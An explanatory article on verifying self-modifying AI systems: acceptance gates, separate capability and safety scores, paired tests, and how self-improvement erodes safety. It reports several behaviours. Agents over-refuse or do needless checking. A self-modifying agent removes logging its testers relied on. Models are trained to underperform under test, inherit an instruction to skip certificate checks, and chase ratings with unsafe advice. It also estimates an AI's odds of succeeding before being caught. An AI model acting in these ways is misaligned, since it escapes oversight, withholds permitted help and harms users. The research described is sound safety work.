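# Safety verification for self-modifying AI systems: measuring, testing and accepting changes

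## Self-modifying systems and the decision to accept a change

A self-modifying AI system proposes lasting changes to its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), prompts, memory, tools or code, or to the procedure that improves it. Safety verification for such a system means checking each proposed change before it takes effect and deciding whether the changed version may replace the current one. The check has to cover safety as well as performance, because a change that makes a system better at its tasks can also make it less safe. Most of the research dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it is in preprints about small or simulated systems.

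That definition covers only lasting changes. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI agent (a language model that works through tools such as a command line) as self-evolving only if its own experience drives the update and the update persistently changes how it acts. Suppose a coding agent writes itself a reminder to run the tests before handing in a patch. If the reminder disappears after one job, the system is the same as before. If the agent saves it in its standing prompt, the reminder affects every later job, and so does any mistake in it.

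### The loop

Under various names, most of these systems run the same loop:

1. The version in use now, the *incumbent*, works through a set of tasks, and the system records what happened.
2. A part of the system called the *proposer* looks at the failures and writes a change. The incumbent with that change applied is the *candidate*.
3. Incumbent and candidate both run on the test tasks.
4. The *gate* compares the results with an *acceptance rule*, a set of conditions fixed before testing. A candidate that meets them becomes the new incumbent.
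5. The next proposal starts from whichever version is now in place.

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a round of self-modification in which the current system stays in place if the gate admits no candidate. A candidate may revise the system's internal checks, but not the final scoring that determines whether it is accepted.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, built a clean example at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. They left the model's weights alone and had the model edit its own *harness*, meaning the prompts, rules, tools and control code around it. The proposer may learn from failed runs on one group of tasks (held-in). It never sees the runs on another group (held-out), which only the gate uses. In each round the software sorts the held-in failures by what the checker rejected and what the agent had done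 to cause it. The same model then acts as proposer and drafts several small edits, each with a note on the failure it targets and what it might break. Every edited harness runs on both groups, and the gate counts how many more tasks it passes than the incumbent: Δ_in on held-in tasks, Δ_ho on held-out ones. It accepts an edit if

Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_ho ≥ 0 and max(Δ_in, Δ_ho) > 0.

An edit that gains ten tasks in one group and loses one in the other therefore fails.

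Zhang and colleagues tried this with three models on three benchmarks, and all nine final harnesses beat the starting ones on both groups. The gains ranged from large to tiny. On AppWorld, a benchmark of jobs that span several apps, the model GLM-5 went from 44.4% to 85.0%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, its held-out score rose from 48.5% to 50.0%. With 33 tasks tried twice each, that is one extra pass in 66 attempts, a difference that luck alone could easily produce. Another weakness of the published algorithm is that it merges edits that pass separately in the same round into one new harness, and first tests the combination when it is already the incumbent.

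This gate uses only *capability scores*, which measure how well the system does its intended tasks. A *safety score* measures how reliably the system avoids specified harms. Testers often use a *harm rate* instead, which is the share of test runs in which a specified harmful event occurs. Self-Harness uses neither, so its gate would accept an edit that helped the agent pass more tasks by, for example, ignoring file permissions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that higher-stakes changes would need a stronger gate than one based on pass rates.

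### What can change, and how to take it back

Self-Harness covers only one kind of change. The other examples in the table come from Wei and colleagues, except the last, which comes from the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

| What changes | Example | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | EmbodiedSWE learns weights from simulated robot runs that passed a check | Reload the old weights, if someone kept them; tracing which behaviour changed can take controlled experiments |
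| Prompts and harness | Self-Harness rewrote one model's opening instruction so that it drafts the required output file early | Restore the old text |
| Memory and skills | RoboRSI revises and reuses a hierarchy of robot skills | Delete the entry, then hunt for whatever grew out of it |
| Tools | A plugin for the coding agent Codex let it write its own lookup and summary tools for spreadsheets | Remove the tool and repair whatever relies on it |
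| Code | HarnessOpt revised the runtime that handles spreadsheet previews, output checks and recovery from tool failures | Revert to the old code, then retest the parts that interact with it |
| The improvement procedure | Hyperagents lets a "meta-agent" edit both the agent that does the tasks and its own way of improving that agent | Restore the old procedure and re-examine every change the new one let through |

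Prompt and code edits are the easiest to revert, but their effects can be large. In figures that Wei and colleagues reproduce, HarnessOpt alone raised GPT-5.4-nano's score on SpreadsheetBench from 29.89% to 76.51% without changing the model's weights. GPT-5.5, a later model, scored 37.37% in its initial harness. If a new harness can change capability that much, a safety result for a model in one harness may not hold for the same model in another.

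The benefits of a lasting change may also appear only after the test is over. In the Codex demonstration, the new tools cut tool calls on the first spreadsheet task from 13 to 3, but the task took 54.9% longer and used 15.7% more tokens (the units of text a model processes). The savings began with the second task. This was a single public demonstration whose two sets of cost figures do not quite agree, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. However, a gate that measured only time and token use on the first task would have rejected the tools, and it would also miss a harm that appears only after several tasks.

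Restoring an old copy of the system is enough only if the change has not spread. Wei and colleagues warn that a temporary workaround in an assistant's memory can become a standing rule, and that recovery then has to include the skills, memories and caches derived from it. Some effects are outside the software. Rolling back a robot's control code changes its next movement but does not repair a worn joint or heal an injured person. Correcting a faulty triage rule does not restore the treatment window a patient missed because of it. When effects are this hard to undo, most of the protection has to come from the decision to accept or reject the change.

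### One version, or a process that keeps changing

Verification of a fixed version can be finished. Testers run the system on enough cases and record their findings, which hold as long as the system and its use stay the same. In a self-modifying system, the findings apply to a version that the next accepted change will replace.

Pu and colleagues separate three claims someone might make about such a system, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that a particular update meets the requirements. The second is that later versions, which inherit the update and build on it, still meet them. The third is that, if the system has also revised its improvement procedure, the new procedure still produces good changes and screens out bad ones.

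Suppose their coding agent keeps submitting untested patches. It could add "run the tests first" to its prompt, and a run on held-out coding tasks would show whether that helps. It could instead change the rule that selects which of its past runs it trains on. The effect of that change appears only in the model that comes out of training, so testing it requires a trial training run. Or the agent could change how it writes such rules, and a fair test would require whole trial cycles of improvement, with an outside standard to judge the final models. The less directly a change affects behaviour, the more work it takes to test and the longer a harmful effect can go unnoticed.

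Inheritance has already caused security problems in an experiment. Roesner and Kohno, whose work Pu and colleagues report, gave Hyperagents a poisoned benchmark containing tasks with self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority vouches for. The meta-agent then added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks, which protect a program from connecting to an impostor. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks they had not seen before. Further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark did not fix the problem. A tester who looked only at the latest edit would have had no reason to suspect anything, because the harmful instruction was added several edits earlier.

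### From proof to test scores

The idea of self-modification is much older than language models. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko (1983) revised its own heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that may rewrite any of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful by the standards it currently holds. (What such a proof would involve comes up in the section on proof.)

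Practical systems do not require proof. Promptbreeder (2023) evolved task prompts together with the prompts that mutate them. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but its coding agent rewrites its own code and relies on benchmark scores instead of proof. One of its versions removed logging that its testers relied on, a case that belongs under hard invariants. The harness optimisers of 2026, including Self-Harness, also accept changes based on test scores.

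The move made self-modification practical but relied on a weaker kind of evidence. *Testing* means running a system on chosen cases and counting the results, which describe only those cases. *Statistical certification* makes a claim about untested cases, with a stated chance of being wrong, and holds only under assumptions about how the tested cases were drawn. GLM-5's extra pass in 66 attempts is a valid test result, but it certifies almost nothing. Wei and colleagues would certify a candidate only on fresh tasks that were not used to make or choose it. Self-Harness does not meet this condition because it reuses its held-out tasks from round to round. *Proof* derives a conclusion from stated premises by logic and covers every case the premises cover, but it can still mislead if the premises describe the world badly.

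A gate that relies on anything short of proof will sometimes make a *false acceptance*, meaning that it accepts a candidate that violates the rule's true requirement because the evidence happened to look good. A gate can also reject a good candidate. Its *power* is the probability that it accepts a candidate that truly meets the requirement, and a gate with very little power is safe mainly because it accepts almost nothing.

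### Where things stand in late 2026

Published loops like Self-Harness make bounded edits and run on fixed benchmarks. AI companies run a larger, slower version of the loop, in which models help build their successors and people still decide what to keep. The figures below are from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and most are self-reported.

Claude made more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing, as reported by Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out that the company did not define "contribution" or say how much of the code reaches production without human retouching. Anthropic also concedes in the filing that no third party has verified several of its operating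 metrics, and it sells the coding tool whose output it is counting. The company says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work, a smaller and perhaps more telling figure (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Company data in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* show AI agents working more hours than humans from March 2026, though agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond.

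Staff self-reports warrant caution. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that the report's survey of model use gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how its questions were framed. In November METR published an outside study of the company, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises. Users of the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them around 12 times as productive. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The two numbers measure different things, but the benchmark figure is far better evidence about the pace of development. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and found that human researchers were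 still in control.

Even this study relies on Anthropic's data and Anthropic's own version of a capability index, and the company redacted much of the report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who summarized one of METR's conclusions as being that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

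According to Rai's account of the filing, the work Anthropic assigns to Claude includes automated evaluations and safety audits. Models are therefore already helping to produce the evidence people use to decide about the next model, though this is not yet a system that rewrites itself unattended. The acceptance rule's standards for that evidence matter whether a script or a committee applies them.

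An acceptance rule can use three kinds of test. A *threshold* is an absolute limit on a score that applies regardless of the incumbent's score. A *non-inferiority margin* is the largest fall in a safety score, or rise in a harm rate, that the rule allows relative to a reference version. A *hard invariant* is a property that every accepted version must have, regardless of any gain in capability.

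## Measuring capability and safety separately

Thresholds and margins both apply to scores, so an acceptance rule must first define what is scored. A score that combines capability and safety can rise even when safety falls. Suppose a gate averages the percentage of tasks a coding agent completes and the percentage of its runs that cause no harm. The incumbent completes 60% of its tasks and causes no harm in 99% of its runs, for a score of 79.5. The candidate completes 70% and causes no harm in 95%, for a score of 82.5. The gate accepts the candidate, even though the share of runs that cause harm has risen fivefold, from 1% to 5%.

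Giving safety more weight does not solve this. In the example, the candidate wins at any weight on safety below about 71%, and above that a large enough gain in capability would still outweigh the same increase in harm. Also, if a combined score falls by a point, nobody can tell from the number whether the agent got worse at its job or more dangerous. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) make a related point about which changes to keep. They say that a change's success shows it is useful but does not authorize wider reuse.

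### Two vectors of scores

The alternative is to keep two vectors, or ordered lists of scores, for each version v of the system:

C(v) = (c₁, …, c_m) for capability and S(v) = (s₁, …, s_k) for safety.

Every entry has its own test set and its own unit. For a coding agent the lists might begin like this:

| Entry | Test set | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| c₁, fixing bugs | Bugs the proposer has never seen | % fixed |
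| c₂, willingness to help | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | % carried out |
| s₁, destructive commands | Jobs where deleting files is a tempting shortcut | Harmful runs per 1,000 |
| s₂, planted instructions | Jobs with an attacker's text hidden in a file or web page | % of attacks resisted |
| s₃, misuse | Requests to write malware | % that yield no working malware |

The gate compares the candidate with the incumbent on each measure separately. There is no natural way to weigh a one-point gain in bugs fixed against one more harmful run per thousand, and separate comparisons mean that nobody has to invent one.

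The safety list needs several entries because different safety tests rank models differently. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Among the 18 models that completed three of the four, the small model Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But it ranked last on R-Judge at recognising harmless records of agent behaviour as harmless, and second-last on InjecAgent at resisting planted instructions.

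Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests with the same label ranked the models alike. Tests of reasoning or knowledge did, but tests of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often agreed weakly or not at all, so averaging them would combine scores that don't rise and fall together. (The tests may still be good, since "bias" may cover several different properties.) Rankings also agreed about as well across most capability labels as within one. An evaluation can therefore use fewer separate capability measures than the labels suggest, but it probably needs more safety measures.

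### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

An entry on the safety list may still track capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave its name to the practice of presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, put them on a common scale and extracted the first principal component, the direction along which the models differ most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. They used each model's position along this direction as its capability score, then correlated these scores with the models' rankings on each safety benchmark.

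Scores on two popular tests of "alignment" with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with general capability. Capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. A developer could therefore have raised an MT-Bench score by training a bigger model and presented the gain as safety work. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good, because a meaningless test would have one too.

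The problem persists. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability rankings than to one another. Their clearest case is BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model. A typical item mentions that a man and a woman go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A biased model may name the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy was more closely related to results on reasoning tests than to results on other bias tests. Greater capability can also lower a fairness score. DecodingTrust-Fair has models predict people's incomes and scores the gaps between groups, so a model that knows more about real income inequality can look less fair.

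A gate probably shouldn't drop every safety test that correlates with capability. If an agent stops deleting the wrong folder because it has become better at reading file paths, its users are safer, and the gate should count that. But the improvement is no evidence about what the agent does when someone asks it to cause damage. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses the agent's written reasoning to distinguish harm it planned from harm it caused by mistake while pursuing something harmless. Better capability should reduce the mistakes, but there is no reason to expect it to stop the agent from planning harm.

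Where capability and safety are distinct, it is unclear how they are related. Wang and colleagues built a capability score from two knowledge tests. The score correlated at +0.60 with success on customer-service tasks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The negative correlation suggests that more knowledgeable models behaved worse, but it shrank to −0.16 with 40 models instead of 21, and the uncertainty is wide enough that there may have been no real change. Two of the safety benchmarks also appeared to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 across eighteen.

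These correlations are also across models from different developers, whereas a gate compares two versions of one system. An industry-wide correlation doesn't determine whether a particular edit will raise or lower that system's capability or safety.

### Harmless because it failed

AgentHarm's score also counts a failed harmful attempt as safe, as Wang and colleagues point out. The score therefore doesn't show whether Llama-3.1-8B came first because it declined harmful tasks or because it tried them and failed. Low capability does not guarantee a high safety score, though. Mistral-Nemo did slightly worse than Llama on graduate-level science questions but scored only 0.35 for safety, against Llama's 0.89.

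*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, offers a simple repair. It sorts every safety-critical moment into a safe action, an unsafe action or no useful action, and the three rates add up to 1. The usual "harmlessness" score is 1 minus the unsafe rate, so it overstates safe choices by exactly the rate of useless ones. Conditional safety leaves those out:

conditional safety = safe actions / (safe actions + unsafe actions).

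Suppose the incumbent meets 100 such moments and acts safely in 40, unsafely in 10 and uselessly in 50. It is 90% harmless, and its conditional safety is 80%. An update then improves its handling of the phone, and it acts safely in 68, unsafely in 17 and uselessly in 15. Conditional safety is still 80%, so the agent's choices are no worse, but it does more harm. The gate should act on the rise from 10 to 17 unsafe actions, because those are the harms people would suffer. Conditional safety helps the developers find the cause of the rise.

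A loss of capability can also look like a loss of safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models, training them further on narrower material. Some of that material consisted of multiple-choice questions, and the models overfitted to it, answering safety questions with a single letter too. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore measure task accuracy, coherence and safety side by side. Without the coherence check, a gate could reject an edit as unsafe when the model had only become incoherent, and developers could end up looking for a safety problem that doesn't exist.

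### Safe because it refuses

A system that refuses everything causes no harm and is useless. Some scores reward it anyway. On R-Judge, models label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe, and the headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π),

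where π is the share of records that really are unsafe. In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690. Wang and colleagues found five real models, out of 21, that scored less. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the same program 0.5, which is what guessing would earn.

Training against attacks can produce something close to this program. According to *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), models trained to resist planted instructions failed at the first step of 47–77% of harmless tasks, before they had seen any text that could have contained an attack. The models they came from failed at that step in 3% of tasks. Agents trained with one method refused to use their tools, and those trained with another mostly produced malformed commands.

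Over-refusal tests catch this by posing harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest, for example, contains 250 such requests and 200 unsafe ones. Desai and colleagues found that models that scored well on refusal tests tended to score poorly on over-refusal tests, which reward helping when help is appropriate. The two kinds of test should therefore be used together. Over-refusal belongs in the capability list because an agent that declines a legitimate job has failed at it.

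Agents can also be over-cautious without refusing anything. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) tests coding agents for needless defensive work, such as running the entire test suite when the evidence justifies only one specified test. Its tasks come in pairs that differ only in the evidence for the extra work. An agent that behaves identically on both tasks is not responding to that evidence. A self-modifying system could easily acquire this habit if its gate penalised harm but not wasted effort.

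### Attempts and successes

For any harm that requires an attempt, the harm rate splits into two factors:

harm rate = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt).

Testers have to define an attempt in advance, for instance as the first action that would bring about the harm if it worked. Accidents need an entry of their own. Here is what can happen when a candidate is both better behaved and more competent than the incumbent:

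| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt | 2% | 1% |
| Attempts that succeed | 10% | 40% |
| Harm rate | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| In 100,000 runs | 2,000 attempts, 200 harms | 1,000 attempts, 400 harms |

The attempt rate halves, but harm doubles because each attempt is four times as likely to succeed. Harm falls only if the attempt rate drops below a quarter of its old value, which here means below 0.5%. A developer who reported only the attempt rate would therefore report an improvement even though harm had doubled.

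*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) found a similar pattern in coding agents tested on tasks that lead to physical actions. With GPT-6 Astra, 72.22% of episodes ended in an unsafe state at low reasoning effort and 94.29% at high effort. No model refused anything at any setting, so a change in refusals cannot explain the rise. Most likely the agent became better at completing harmful instructions, though it may also have followed planted instructions more often. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) likewise describes the most dangerous agents as those that combine high capability with safety behaviour that breaks easily.

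Counting only completed harms has the opposite problem, because it misses attempts that were blocked. In one condition of *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%. Permission checks around the model stopped the other half of the attempts. A later version that learned to get past those checks could complete twice as many violations without attempting more.

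The attempt rate is also easier to estimate than the harm rate. In 1,000 runs of the incumbent in the table, testers would expect about 20 attempts but only two harms, which is too few for a precise estimate.

*Safety Cases* (2024), an early proposal for how developers could argue that an AI system is safe, already treated the two factors as separate claims and extended them to repeated attempts. If each try is independent, the chance that the system succeeds before anyone catches it is

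P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)].

If a system has a 10% chance of success and a 30% chance of being caught on each try, and keeps trying until one or the other happens, it has a 25% chance of succeeding before it is caught. The true figure could be higher, since a system that fails unnoticed may learn something about the controls for its next try.

### Comparing two versions

In a *paired evaluation*, incumbent and candidate run on the same cases, and testers analyse the difference on each case. Let xᵢ be the incumbent's score on case i, yᵢ the candidate's, and δᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ. Over n independent cases the mean difference has variance

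Var(δ̄) = (σₓ² + σᵧ² − 2ρσₓσᵧ) / n,

where σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances of the two versions' scores and ρ is the correlation between them. With separate test sets the last term disappears. In practice testers can calculate the standard error, the typical size of the error from sampling, directly as sd(δ)/√n.

Say both versions pass about 80% of 500 tasks. Each then has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and on separate sets of tasks the standard error of the difference is 2.5 percentage points. If they run on the same tasks and ρ is 0.8, it drops to 1.1 points. Without pairing, that precision would take five times as many tasks. Small edits tend to leave most results unchanged, so pairing suits self-modifying systems well. It helps much less with rare harms that strike the two versions on different cases. (How large a difference the gate should tolerate, and how to test for it, comes under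 non-inferiority margins.)

Fresh cases matter as much as pairing, because a proposer can tune its changes to a fixed test set even if it sees only the gate's verdicts. The cases also need to represent the hazard. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a test can give the same score every time and still miss much of what it is meant to measure. It recommends that testers state the intended interpretation, the population, the procedure and the decision at stake before they interpret a difference.

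A deterministic audit or a judge model then scores the runs. The audit uses a fixed rule to check what happened, such as whether the agent deleted a file, opened a connection or changed a permission. A judge model reads the record and assesses it. Judge models can handle questions that no simple rule covers, but they also influence the results. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks and found that a shared judge-model format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. Two safety entries may therefore agree mainly because of how they are scored. Reliability also varies by task. Wang and colleagues found that a second judge closely reproduced the model scores for blackmail and leaks (a correlation of 0.97), but agreement on AgentHarm refusals was only 0.69.

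*ParanoiaEval* sensibly uses a judge model only to assess whether the agent's amount of checking was warranted. Fixed checks confirm that the agent ran a relevant test and left the files unchanged, and simple counters log its commands and running time. However, fixed rules can leave some outputs unscored. On InjecAgent, the share of a model's outputs that were valid enough to score ranged from 38.7% to 100%. Wang and colleagues also calculated the results with all invalid outputs counted as safe, and with all of them counted as successful attacks. A cautious gate would count them as successful attacks.

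Finally, testers need to know how likely an attempt to cause harm is to succeed, but a well-behaved system makes few attempts that they can study. They can remove the system's refusals and filters, put it in an isolated environment and instruct it to carry out the harm. Multiplying the ordinary version's attempt rate by the success rate in this test gives a rough estimate of how likely the system is to cause the harm. The estimate is rough because an attempt on command may differ from a spontaneous one, and because a system may behave differently when it recognises a test, which a separate section covers.

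### Acceptance Cards

Several of these precautions come together in a proposed standard for claims that a training method has made a model safer. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Acceptance Cards*, deal with one narrow kind of safety gain. They first train a model to do worse on questions that look like a test than on the same questions in ordinary use. The difference in accuracy is the installed gap:

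gap = accuracy in ordinary use − accuracy under test.

A defence is supposed to shrink it. Konrad and colleagues accept such a claim only if it passes four checks:

| Check | What the defence must show | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Over 5,000 random resamplings of 48 questions, the 95% interval for the change in the gap lies wholly below zero | Luck with a small set of questions |
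| Fresh subjects | On 300 questions from subjects absent from training, the gap shrinks by more than two standard errors, calculated both with and without pairing | A gain tied to familiar subjects |
| Mechanism | The change in the weights matches the kind of defence its developers claim | A wrong explanation of why it works |
| Transfer | The same recipe shrinks the gap on a different task by a similar amount | A gain on one task only |

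The reliability check uses 20 phrasings of each question, for 960 evaluations in all, but resamples whole questions because phrasings of the same question are not independent evidence. The mechanism check compares how far the new weights move along the direction that creates the gap with how far they move along the direction that teaches the task. A ratio of 0.6 or more indicates that the defence dampens learning in general, and a lower ratio indicates that it targets the gap.

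An audit of 46 cells, each a combination of recipe, model, task and random seed, found none that passed all four checks. Six are undefended baselines, and only 14 or 15 (the preprint gives both figures) have a reliability result, so most could not have passed all four. Three cells, which used the same recipe with different seeds, passed the reliability check, but all three failed on fresh subjects. In one of them, the gap shrank by 15.6 points on the original questions but by only 5.2 on the fresh ones, where passing required at least 7.4. SafeLoRA, a published method that adjusts fine-tuning updates to protect safety training, was the only defence with results for all four checks. It failed all four, or three if its mechanism counts as general dampening. Konrad and colleagues limit that verdict to this kind of gap in one small model, Gemma-2-2B-it.

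The near miss narrowed its gap by 15.6 points, but its accuracy in ordinary use fell by 11.9 points, from 52.9% to 41.0%, so its accuracy under test rose by only about 3.7 points. Roughly three quarters of the apparent safety gain came from the model getting worse at ordinary questions. Konrad and colleagues report lost accuracy as a drawback but leave accuracy out of the pass rule. They suggest that users add their own minimum, and a gate for self-modifying systems should require one.

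The audit contains no defence known to work, so it cannot show whether a good defence would meet the standard. Konrad lists *Acceptance Cards* on his website as under review at NeurIPS 2026.

### Following the scores across versions

An Acceptance Card covers one claim about one recipe, but a self-modifying system keeps producing new versions, so the two vectors become a table with a row for each. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proposes evaluation at four levels: a single version, an accepted update, the whole sequence of updates, and the lineage of everything that inherits from them. The lineage level covers cases like the inherited instruction to skip certificate checks, as well as habits a model picks up by training on another agent's work.

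Blocking a harmful action once does not show that the memory or skill behind it is gone. Chen and colleagues add that a repair should be tested by letting the system resume learning and then checking whether the behaviour returns. They found little evidence of this kind in a pool of 683 papers.

Testing a change to the improvement procedure itself requires a larger-scale paired design, which Pu and colleagues call paired continuations. Testers let two copies of the same version continue from the same point with equal budgets, one under the old procedure and one under the new, and compare what each produces. They record total resource use separately, so that they don't mistake a procedure that only uses more resources for a better one. Pu and colleagues want capability, adherence to constraints and human oversight measured on the same sequence of versions, but the studies of reused improvement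 procedures they reviewed concentrate on capability gains.

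## Why a change can raise capability and lower safety

A gate that scores only capability does nothing to preserve safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual goal in designing self-evolving agents as maximising total utility over a series of tasks. Utility typically measures performance, and the sum has no term for harm. Three changes that each let an agent complete ten more tasks therefore score the same, even if one improves safety, one leaves it unchanged and one ruins it.

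### The gradient argument

Treat the system's settings as a point x, and for simplicity give it a single capability score C(x) and a single safety score S(x). A small change d then alters the scores by about

ΔC ≈ ∇C · d and ΔS ≈ ∇S · d,

where the gradient ∇C is the direction in which capability rises fastest, and ∇S is the same for safety.

Suppose there are only two settings, so that every version is a point on a map and every change is a step. Capability rises fastest to the east and safety rises fastest to the northeast. Any step with some eastward movement raises capability, and any step more than 90° away from northeast lowers safety. A step between south and southeast therefore raises capability and lowers safety.

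If the angle between the capability and safety gradients is θ, the directions that raise capability but lower safety fill a wedge θ wide, out of the 180° that raise capability. A quarter of the capability-raising directions lower safety when θ is 45°, half do at 90°, and all do at 180°. The wedge disappears only when the gradients point in exactly the same direction. The same shares hold for random small steps in a system with millions of settings. Two unrelated directions in so large a space are nearly perpendicular, so if the two scores were unrelated, about half of the small changes that raise capability would also lower safety.

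The argument shows that harmful changes exist, but not that a proposer will find them. A proposer could instead find changes that raise both capability and safety. Real proposers try edits and keep the ones that score well, so the outcome depends on which kinds of edit raise the score.

Adding a tool or deleting an instruction is also a discrete jump, so it has no gradient. A gate that checks only ΔC will still accept the change, whatever ΔS is. Large jumps are especially risky for a system with well-trained safeguards, because its safety score may already be near the maximum, and almost any large change would lower it.

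### Misevolution

Shao and colleagues use the word *misevolution* for self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended, even without an attacker. They tested changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it calls models and combines their answers). They also tried a simple fix in each of the four areas. These are the results for weights, memory and workflow (those for tools come under tools and skills):

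| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: a 7-billion-parameter model trained on coding tasks it set itself | Safe answers | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory: a coding agent reused lessons from earlier bug fixes | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow: an automated search rearranged a coding agent's steps | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

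The fixes were extra safety training, a prompt telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, and a safety reminder in one step of the workflow. Each recovered only part of the lost safety. The results each come from a single system on a single benchmark, so the effect sizes will not carry over to other agents, but the mechanisms may.

### Caution that costs task success

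Some safeguards lower the capability score, and a gate that scores only capability rewards their removal. Suppose a coding agent asks for confirmation before it deletes files. In five of every 100 test jobs nobody answers and the job fails. An edit that drops the question can gain up to five points. If no test job involves a mistaken deletion, the edit appears to cost nothing. Gong and colleagues call the gradual weakening of a once reliable constraint *safety-property erosion*, and they recommend security checks during selection so that such shortcuts never get in. (A change can also remove one of two overlapping safeguards without moving any score, a problem for a later section.)

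The workflow result in the table shows that such a change can look harmless. AFlow, a search tool, improved an agent's score on ordinary programming problems over 20 rounds. The winning workflow made three independent attempts at each problem and selected one. On harmful requests, the selection step tended to select the more detailed program. In one case, it selected a program that actually communicated with an attacker's server instead of a simulation that only printed messages.

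A rough calculation suggests that this step explains most of the loss. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do, it should refuse 0.363³ = 4.8% of requests. Shao and colleagues measured 5.6%. The attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, so the close match is partly luck. But the refusal rate could have fallen without the underlying model becoming more likely to write malware on any single attempt, because the new workflow made three attempts and discarded the refusals.

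Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

### Further training

The model in the first row of the table was trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them. Shao and colleagues ran this training for 200 steps and tested safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, even though the self-made data contained nothing explicitly harmful, probably because the training rewarded solutions but never refusals, so nothing maintained the habit of refusing. However, some of these models started as base models, which normally have not had the safety training of a finished assistant, so they had less safety to lose.

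SEAgent learned to operate a computer by practising on tasks built around its own recent failures. After this training, it carried out the kinds of harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

### Shortcuts from stored experience

The memory result involved no training. SE-Agent (a different system, despite the name) distilled strategies from three rounds of fixing real software bugs. Shao and colleagues then put those strategies in its prompt and asked it for harmful code. Refusals fell by 45 percentage points, while the share of harmful requests it completed rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded. A later version that was better at coding could complete some of those requests, causing more harm even if it refused just as often.

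An agent can also learn from its memory to chase good ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the ratings they earned. In one case, the record showed that reassurance had always pleased patients, and the agent advised a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The seven models they tested made the unsafe choice in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the memories. The researchers wrote the memories to make the unsafe choice tempting, so the figure measures how readily models follow such a pattern, not how often one arises.

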